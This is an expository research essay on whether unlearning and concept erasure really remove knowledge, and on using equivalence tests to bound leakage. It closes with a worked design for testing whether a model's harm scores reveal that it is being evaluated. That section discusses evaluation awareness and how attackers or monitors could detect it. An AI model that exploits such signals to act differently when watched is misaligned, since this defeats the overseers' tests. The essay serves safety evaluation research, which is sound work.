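Most unlearning methods start from a network that has already learned the unwanted knowledge. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on image classifiers that were supposed to forget one or more classes, such as aeroplanes. The networks' own accuracy on the forgotten classes usually fell to almost zero. Gao and colleagues then froze each network's last hidden layer and trained a linear probe on it with images of every class, including the forgotten ones. For many of the methods, the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes was close to the original network's.

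The explanation lies in the network's last step. For an image with features h, the classifier gives class k the score wₖ · h plus a constant and chooses the class with the highest score. After long training, the features of each class gather around their average μₖ, and the weights wₖ point in the same direction as μₖ. Gao and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which an unlearning method increases the error on class k while these averages stay fixed. The best new weights for the class are

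wₖ = −(1 − γ) μₖ, with γ between 0 and 1.

Images of class k still have features near μₖ, but the classifier's weights for class k now point in the opposite direction. The classifier therefore never assigns these images to class k, although their features are as distinctive as before.

Gao and colleagues confirmed that this is enough by unlearning with the last layer alone. They retrained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, with random labels for one class. Accuracy on that class fell to zero, while accuracy on the other nine was 93.4 per cent, slightly better than when they retrained the whole network in the same way. The features were unchanged, so the method had removed nothing from them, but a test of outputs would not have shown this.

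When a method retrains the whole network, a successful probe is harder to interpret, because a network trained without a class may also have features that distinguish that class from others. Gao and colleagues therefore also probed networks trained from scratch without the forgotten classes. The table shows the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes. NegGrad+ increases the error on those classes, and SCRUB trains the network to differ from the original on them. Both are also designed to preserve performance on the other classes.

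| Forgotten classes | Original (%) | Never trained on them (%) | Random labels (%) | NegGrad+ (%) | SCRUB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 94.0 | 77.4 | 92.5 | 67.1 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 class | 75.0 | 85.2 | 79.0 | 67.2 | 72.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 75.9 | 60.9 | 72.1 | 62.3 | 66.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes | 66.1 | 30.4 | 57.8 | 54.7 | 56.9 |

The comparison changes the conclusion in some cases. For one class of CIFAR-100, the probe did better on the never-trained network than on any of the unlearned ones, so its success on those is not evidence that they kept what they had learned. The 85.2 per cent is odd because it exceeds the accuracy for the original network. One possible reason is that this score counts only images of the forgotten class. A probe that assigns too many images to that class scores well, and its mistakes appear only in the accuracy for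 other classes.

The best evidence of retained knowledge comes from Tiny-ImageNet with 20 forgotten classes. The unlearned networks in the table scored at least 24 points higher than the never-trained network, although their outputs were correct for at most 5.5 per cent of images from those classes.

Gao and colleagues propose a remedy that ties each class's weights to the average of its features, so that an unlearning method can't succeed by turning the weights around. Combined with UNSIR, which damages the weights for a class using specially generated noise, this reduced probe accuracy for one class of CIFAR-10 to 31.2 per cent. Accuracy on the other classes was 91.8 per cent, about two points below the original network's. When they combined the remedy with random labels instead, the probe still scored 85.7 per cent on the same CIFAR-10 class, compared with 77.4 per cent for a network never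 trained on that class. This contradicts their claim that the remedy consistently leaves less information than never training on the class.

### Erased concepts in image generators

The same question arises for diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Developers may want such a model to stop producing a particular object or an artist's style. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, propose two mechanisms by which erasure could work. Bayes' rule helps to explain the difference:

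P(image | prompt) ∝ P(image) · P(prompt | image).

A method for erasing a concept, such as churches, from an image generator may weaken the connection between the prompt and the image, so that the model avoids churches when asked for one but could still draw them. Or it may make images of churches unlikely whatever the prompt. Lu and colleagues call the first guidance-based avoidance and the second destruction-based removal.

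They tested seven erasure methods on 13 concepts. For six of the methods, the table shows the percentage of generated images in which a classifier detected the concept, as reported in the May 2025 preprint. UCE, ESD-x and RECE mainly change how the prompt guides the image. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains against them. The task vector method trains the model towards the concept, then moves its weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent directly lowers the concept's likelihood.

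| Test | UCE | ESD-x | RECE | STEREO | Task vector | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Optimised prompt (textual inversion) | 71.2 | 65.9 | 58.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Completing a partial image | 62.1 | 54.8 | 45.4 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Extra noise | 21.9 | 30.7 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.7 |
| Unrelated concepts, ordinary prompt | 75.0 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 52.8 | 60.4 | 52.2 |

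All six methods appear successful when tested with ordinary prompts. Textual inversion, which searches for a numerical prompt that produces the concept, recovered it in most images after UCE, ESD-x and RECE. In the partial-image test, the original model performs the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finishes the picture. STEREO resisted the optimised prompts fairly well but failed this test about a fifth of the time. The task vector model resisted textual inversion, but it still produced recognisable versions of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* when asked to fill in a hidden part of an image.

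Some of these tests supply part of the knowledge they are meant to detect. A partial image produced by ten steps of the original model may already contain the outline of a church. Lu and colleagues also steered the edited models with a separate classifier trained to recognise the concept, which adds its own information about what the concept looks like. An image recovered in these tests is therefore weaker evidence that the edited model still has the knowledge than an image recovered without these aids.

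Lu and colleagues added more noise after each denoising step, which let the model explore other possible images. This test gives the cleanest evidence because the extra noise is random and contains no information about the concept. ESD-x produced the concept 30.7 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 per cent for ordinary prompts. They ran the test several times and kept the image that best matched the concept, which inflates the score somewhat. But if they kept the best of seven images, one for each noise level they tried, selection alone could raise the score from 3.6 per cent to at most about 25 per cent.

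Lu and colleagues also tracked how the images changed as the erasure grew stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images moved steadily away from the concept and often settled on one particular substitute. With ESD-x, the images changed more abruptly and the substitutes varied. They take this as support for the two mechanisms, but acknowledge that avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes.

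Gradient ascent had the lowest scores with optimised prompts and partial images, but it also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. The classifier detected those concepts in only 52.2 per cent of images, compared with 75.0 per cent for UCE. The model may have failed to draw a church partly because it had become less able to draw in general, so the low scores don't prove that gradient ascent removed knowledge of churches specifically.

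### Does retraining teach the knowledge afresh?

Testing only a network's outputs can't detect knowledge that the last layer suppresses. A decoder trained on frozen features can, but only if those features make the knowledge usable for that kind of decoder. Retraining the whole network can also restore knowledge that earlier layers no longer pass on. If retraining with plenty of data fails to bring a capability back, that is stronger evidence of removal than a decoder's failure to find it.

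A success is harder to interpret. Someone who trains a network on virology papers may recover hidden knowledge or simply teach it virology, and a new decoder for digits can likewise learn the shape of a 3 from its own training images. The best answer to this objection is to give the same training to a network that never learned the subject. Let A be the performance after training on data D. Then

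retained knowledge ≈ A(edited network, D) − A(never-trained network, D).

Relearning speed gives a similar comparison. The model unlearned with RMU recovered its knowledge of biology in 50 steps, while the two filtered models needed 325 and 350, so most of the RMU model's knowledge must have survived the unlearning. The routed model took as long as the strictly filtered one, which is good evidence that little knowledge of biology remained outside the deleted part.

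The comparison is fair only if the two networks are otherwise about equally capable, because a damaged network may relearn everything slowly. The routed model was slightly worse than the filtered ones on general text, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the retraining with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when those models matched the routed model's general ability. In the later stages, the routed model relearned biology at about the same rate as the weakly filtered one, so some of its apparent advantage over that filter may have come from being a weaker model overall.

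The baseline model also has to lack the unwanted knowledge. If a filter misses half of the virology papers, the baseline has still trained on virology, and matching it would prove little. For the image generators, a proper baseline would be trained from scratch without any pictures of the concept. It would show how often such a model completes a partly finished image of a church as a church anyway, but training one for each of 13 concepts would take a great deal of computation.

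Whether a never-trained network is the right standard depends on the claim. If people ask a company to remove their data, the aim is a network that behaves as if it had never seen the data, so it can keep features it would have learned anyway. If a developer claims that nobody can use a model to make a biological weapon, what an attacker can achieve matters more than how the model compares with a never-trained network. Roland and colleagues say their test with half a million tokens models a limited adversary, and they expect that more data or computation would partly restore knowledge of a subject even in filtered models. The strictly filtered Wikipedia model matched an ordinary model at predicting biology text after about 92 million tokens of retraining, so an attacker with that much text wouldn't need any knowledge to have survived in the model.

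## A worked assessment of a claim of isolation

Researchers often support a claim that two things are separate with a test that found no link between them. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026) rely on two such tests in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*. Their method, LatentPre, removes bias from the data used to train a classifier, for instance one that predicts loan defaults. It blocks the influence of a suspect attribute, such as a postcode, and adds a hidden attribute, estimated from the data, that might represent local economic conditions. The hidden attribute is supposed to be independent of sex and race.

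To verify this, Zheng and colleagues calculated the normalised mutual information, which is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They also ran a chi-square test, which compares the number of people in each combination of categories with the number expected under independence. On three datasets, the normalised mutual information was always below 0.001 and the average p-value always above 0.01, the thresholds they use to treat any dependence as negligible.

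A p-value above 0.01 can't verify independence, because collecting less data makes a p-value that high more likely. Suppose guesses about people's sex are right in 118 of 200 balanced cases, or 59 per cent. The p-value is 0.011, so these guesses would pass the test for independence. Lowering the threshold normally makes a test stricter, but it would make this one even easier to pass.

Zheng and colleagues' own samples were much larger than 200. The smallest dataset, COMPAS, has 6,130 records, enough for the chi-square test to detect a correlation of about 0.05 between the hidden attribute and sex four times out of five. The results therefore support the claim that the hidden attribute is at most weakly related to sex. They don't show what a classifier could infer about sex by combining the hidden attribute with others. When useful attributes were missing or under suspicion, LatentPre reduced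 discrimination in the classifiers' predictions by only 46 to 50 per cent on COMPAS, compared with at least 75 per cent on the other datasets. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that powerful classifiers may still exploit correlations among several attributes in COMPAS.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the dependence is at least as large as a tolerance fixed in advance:

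H₀: dependence ≥ tolerance

H₁: dependence < tolerance.

With too little data, the researcher can't reject H₀ and so can't claim separation.

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) illustrates this with the heart rates of two small groups. The difference was not significant (p = 0.28), but the data also couldn't rule out a difference of more than three beats per minute, so the comparison was inconclusive. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one against each end of the tolerated range. At the 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely within the range.

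Not every test called an equivalence test works this way. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) describes an "equivalence test" whose null hypothesis is that a probability lies within a tolerance of one half. Failing to reject that hypothesis is weak evidence that the probability is close to one half, for the same reason that a high p-value is weak evidence of independence.

A hypothetical developer claims that a model's harm-detection representation carries no information about whether the model is being evaluated. The representation consists of 16 scores, one for each category of harm, and a monitor converts them into one of four alarm levels.

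The alarm levels are the easier part to test, because a table with two rows and four columns describes their whole relationship with evaluation. Ostrovski (2026), in *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables*, provides suitable tests. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of cases in row i and column j, and let rᵢ and cⱼ be the row and column totals. For a table with k₁ rows and k₂ columns, one of the two measures of dependence is

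d = √(k₁k₂ · Σ(pᵢⱼ − rᵢcⱼ)²).

The simpler version of the test calculates d from the sample and estimates its standard error. It rejects H₀ at the 5 per cent level if

d + 1.645 · (standard error) ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerance. A second version simulates samples from tables whose dependence is exactly ε, to find out how small d could be by chance.

If half of the cases are evaluations, someone who sees only the alarm level can identify evaluations with an accuracy of at most 50 per cent plus ε/2. The table shows the smallest tolerance that the simulation version can establish nine times out of ten when the rows and columns are independent and all categories are equally common.

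| Cases | Smallest tolerance (ε) | Highest accuracy it allows (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.268 | 63.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.120 | 56.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.038 | 51.9 |

This limit applies to every reader of the alarm level, including ones nobody has built, because a reader can use only what is in the table.

The tests are approximate. With a nominal error rate of 5 per cent, the simulation version wrongly indicated near-independence up to 9 per cent of the time for some tables, and up to 13 per cent with the other measure of dependence. Ostrovski advises caution when a category is nearly empty. For the measure above, using a tolerance of 0.18 in place of the real 0.2 kept the error rate under 5 per cent for every table tried.

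One of Ostrovski's examples shows why the tolerance must be chosen before the test. Among 217 patients taking a drug for high blood pressure, an ordinary chi-square test of gender against treatment outcome gives a p-value of about 0.57. The smallest tolerance at which the equivalence tests could establish approximate independence was between 0.141 and 0.228, depending on the version of the test. Ostrovski concludes that, given the small sample, the two variables can be considered approximately independent. But a small sample is a reason to withhold judgement rather than accept a larger tolerance.

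### What is missing for vectors

A table isn't feasible for 16 continuous scores, but Dette and Kroll (2024), in *Detecting practically significant dependencies in infinite dimensional data via distance correlations*, offer an equivalence test for vectors. It can reject the hypothesis that the distance correlation is at least as large as a chosen tolerance, although it needs larger samples than their test for the presence of dependence. They also explain that a permutation test is hard to adapt because it shows how the statistic behaves when the dependence is zero, while an equivalence test is based on how the statistic behaves when the dependence equals the tolerance.

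Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, develop similar tests for whether two distributions are close. They cite a 2023 kernel test of approximate independence, but show that its normal approximation can fail when the tolerance is small, which leads to too many false findings of closeness. Their alternative resamples the data, which controls this error better but reduces power.

Both approaches use a tolerance that is hard to interpret. A distance correlation of 0.05 doesn't correspond to a particular attacker accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues showed that in high dimensions the measure can be small despite a complete nonlinear dependence.

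Measures that limit what any reader could recover need too much data. They compare true pairs with shuffled pairs, which means comparing two unknown distributions. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, study how many samples this takes when there are N possible values. The number grows as N to the power of two-thirds for distinguishing exact equality from a large difference, and roughly as N/log N for distinguishing a small difference from a large one. With 40 yes-or-no features, there are about a trillion possible values, so ignoring constants, the requirement rises from about 100 million samples to about 40 billion. Forty such features is a small number for a neural representation.

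For the 16 scores, the developer can therefore test only a narrower claim, about attackers of stated kinds.

### Stating the claim

A related result gives some reason to doubt the claim before testing it. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose activity changed when a model wrote that it was in a test. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their usual average activity nearly eliminated such remarks. In the model QwQ-32B, it also reduced refusals, even in responses without any such remark. When Feng and colleagues preserved the neurons' effect along the refusal direction, about half of the lost refusals returned. Refusal isn't the same as harm detection, but representations related to harm may well be connected with those related to evaluation in other models too.

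Next, the developer has to specify the inputs. On ordinary data, the claim would be false simply because safety tests contain many harmful requests. Suppose half of all evaluation prompts are harmful, compared with 1 per cent of ordinary ones. An attacker who guesses "evaluation" only when a perfect harm detector flags a prompt would be right on half of the evaluation prompts and 99 per cent of the ordinary ones, which is 74.5 per cent accuracy on equal numbers of each.

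The tasks in the two groups should therefore be the same. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute collected tasks from its staff's everyday use of Claude Code, a programming assistant, summarised them, and ran them in an evaluation environment. The developer could start with 50,000 such summaries and randomly assign half to an evaluation environment and half to an ordinary one. Both groups should use summaries, because otherwise an attacker could tell the groups apart just by recognising a summary. Small artefacts can have a large effect. In Devbunova's experiment, deleting leftover answer fields from rewritten prompts raised the share that a probe classified as evaluation from 55–70 per cent to 94–95 per cent.

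The class of readers consists of five attackers: a linear probe, a quadratic probe, a small neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Each trains on 40,000 tasks and is tested on the other 10,000, half from each environment.

The developer also sets a tolerance of 52 per cent accuracy, which for a balanced label implies at least 0.0012 bits of information. The amount can be higher, because an attacker who is certain about 4 per cent of tasks and guesses on the rest also scores 52 per cent but has 0.04 bits. The tolerance also applies to one task at a time. If errors are independent, a majority vote over 100 tasks from the same environment would be right about 66 per cent of the time, so 52 per cent may be too lenient if an attacker can observe a long session.

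A balanced label also makes a low result more informative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a probe for evaluation shared less than 0.04 nats with a judge's score for whether a model had mentioned being in a test. For one of the six models, 99.83 per cent of responses scored zero. The entropy of that model's scores was about 0.014 nats, so the true mutual information had to be below 0.04 whatever the probe contained.

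### Planting signals of known strength

Before looking at the real results, the developer should check that the attackers can find a signal as large as the tolerance. To do this, they shuffle the labels in a copy of the data to remove any real relationship, then alter the scores so that the best possible attacker would be right 52 per cent of the time. The attackers then train from scratch on the altered copy.

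Each score has a standard deviation of 1. The linear signal adds 0.05 to one score during evaluation and subtracts 0.05 in ordinary use. The pairwise signal adds 0.063 times one score to another during evaluation and subtracts it in ordinary use. The averages stay the same, but the two scores have the same sign slightly more often during evaluation than in ordinary use. The three-way signal adds 0.05 to a third score or subtracts 0.05 from it, depending on the environment and whether the first two scores have the same sign.

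If the original scores are independent and normally distributed, we can calculate roughly how well two of the attackers would do after training on 40,000 tasks.

| Planted signal | Best possible accuracy (%) | Linear probe (%) | Quadratic probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 52.0 | 51.9 | 51.3 |
| Pairwise | 52.0 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Three-way | 52.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

With 10,000 test cases, an accuracy above about 50.8 per cent is significantly better than chance at the 5 per cent level. The linear probe would usually find the linear signal, and the quadratic probe would usually find the linear and pairwise signals. Neither can find the three-way signal. No simple formula predicts how the other three attackers will perform, so the developer has to run them, preferably many times with the signal planted in different scores. If none of them reliably finds the three-way signal either, the developer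 should report this failure along with the successes.

The quadratic probe does worse than the linear one on the linear signal because it has 152 weights to estimate instead of 16, and each adds some noise. This effect would be much larger if the claim concerned a complete state of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe trained on 40,000 tasks would then reach only about 50.3 per cent accuracy on a linear signal that allows 52 per cent, and the test would usually miss the signal. Reaching 51.8 per cent would take about seven million training tasks. Near-chance accuracy on a large representation may therefore be due to too little training data, even if the representation contains the signal.

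### The attackers' results

Now suppose the attackers train on the real data and the most accurate is the quadratic probe, which is right on 5,040 of the 10,000 test tasks, or 50.4 per cent. The one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is

0.504 + 1.645 · √(0.504 · 0.496 / 10,000) ≈ 0.512.

This is below the tolerance of 52 per cent, so the developer can reject the hypothesis that this attacker's true accuracy is 52 per cent or more. An attacker that was right only 48 per cent of the time would be as useful as one that was right 52 per cent of the time, since somebody could reverse its answers. The 90 per cent interval, from 49.6 to 51.2 per cent, also rules out an accuracy that low.

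With only 200 test tasks and 101 correct answers, the accuracy would be 50.5 per cent, almost the same. But the upper limit would be

0.505 + 1.645 · √(0.505 · 0.495 / 200) ≈ 0.563.

This is inconclusive, because the data are compatible both with chance and with a leak as large as the one Elazar and Goldberg found. Neither result differs significantly from chance (p = 0.21 and p = 0.44), so an ordinary test would have led to the same conclusion for both.

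Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends planning the sample size in advance. If an attacker's true accuracy is 50 per cent, the developer needs about 5,400 test tasks for a 90 per cent chance of showing that it is below 52 per cent. Showing that it is below 51 per cent would take four times as many.

A leak can also be real but within the tolerance. At 51.0 per cent on 10,000 tasks, the interval would run from 50.2 to 51.8 per cent. The developer should then say that the scores carry information about evaluation, but that this attacker could use very little of it.

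### Five attackers instead of one

Testing five attackers affects the search for a leak and the upper limit differently. If every attacker were really at chance and their errors were unrelated, the probability that at least one would be significant at the 5 per cent level is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

A permutation test can correct for choosing the best of five attackers by taking the highest of their accuracies after every shuffle of the test labels. For a best accuracy of 50.4 per cent, the corrected p-value would be between about 0.21, if the attackers all gave the same answers, and 0.70, if their answers were unrelated. The test is valid here because the developer assigned the environments at random. A second permutation test, using HSIC on the 16 scores, might find a dependence that all five attackers missed. However, neither p-value gives an upper limit on the dependence.

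Showing that every attacker is below the tolerance doesn't need such a correction. *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Berger that several equivalence tests can each use the 5 per cent level if all of them have to succeed. If the overall claim is false, at least one attacker really reaches the tolerance, and that attacker's test would wrongly find it below the tolerance at most 5 per cent of the time. Requiring every test to succeed reduces power, because each extra attacker adds another chance to fail.

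The developer does need a correction if it reports a separate limit for each attacker and wants all five to hold at once. Using the 1 per cent level for each raises the quadratic probe's limit from 51.2 to 51.6 per cent, still within the tolerance. The developer also needs a correction if it tests several representations and reports whichever one passes. It should choose settings such as the size of the neural network using part of the training data, because choosing them to make an attacker fail on the test tasks would invalidate the limit.

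All these limits apply to the five trained attackers. A pairwise signal that allowed a score of 52 per cent would probably have raised the quadratic probe's score to about 51.4 per cent, above its limit of 51.2, so the results are also evidence against such signals. They provide little evidence about three-way signals, or about a trigger phrase too rare to appear in the sample.

At most, these results would therefore justify the following claim: "We trained five attackers, each on 40,000 tasks, to identify from the 16 harm scores for a single task whether it ran in our evaluation environment or our ordinary one. On everyday programming tasks randomly assigned to the two environments, we are 95 per cent confident that none of these attackers is more than 51.2 per cent accurate. Our checks would usually have found a linear or pairwise signal that allowed 52 per cent accuracy, but not a three-way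 signal of that strength."
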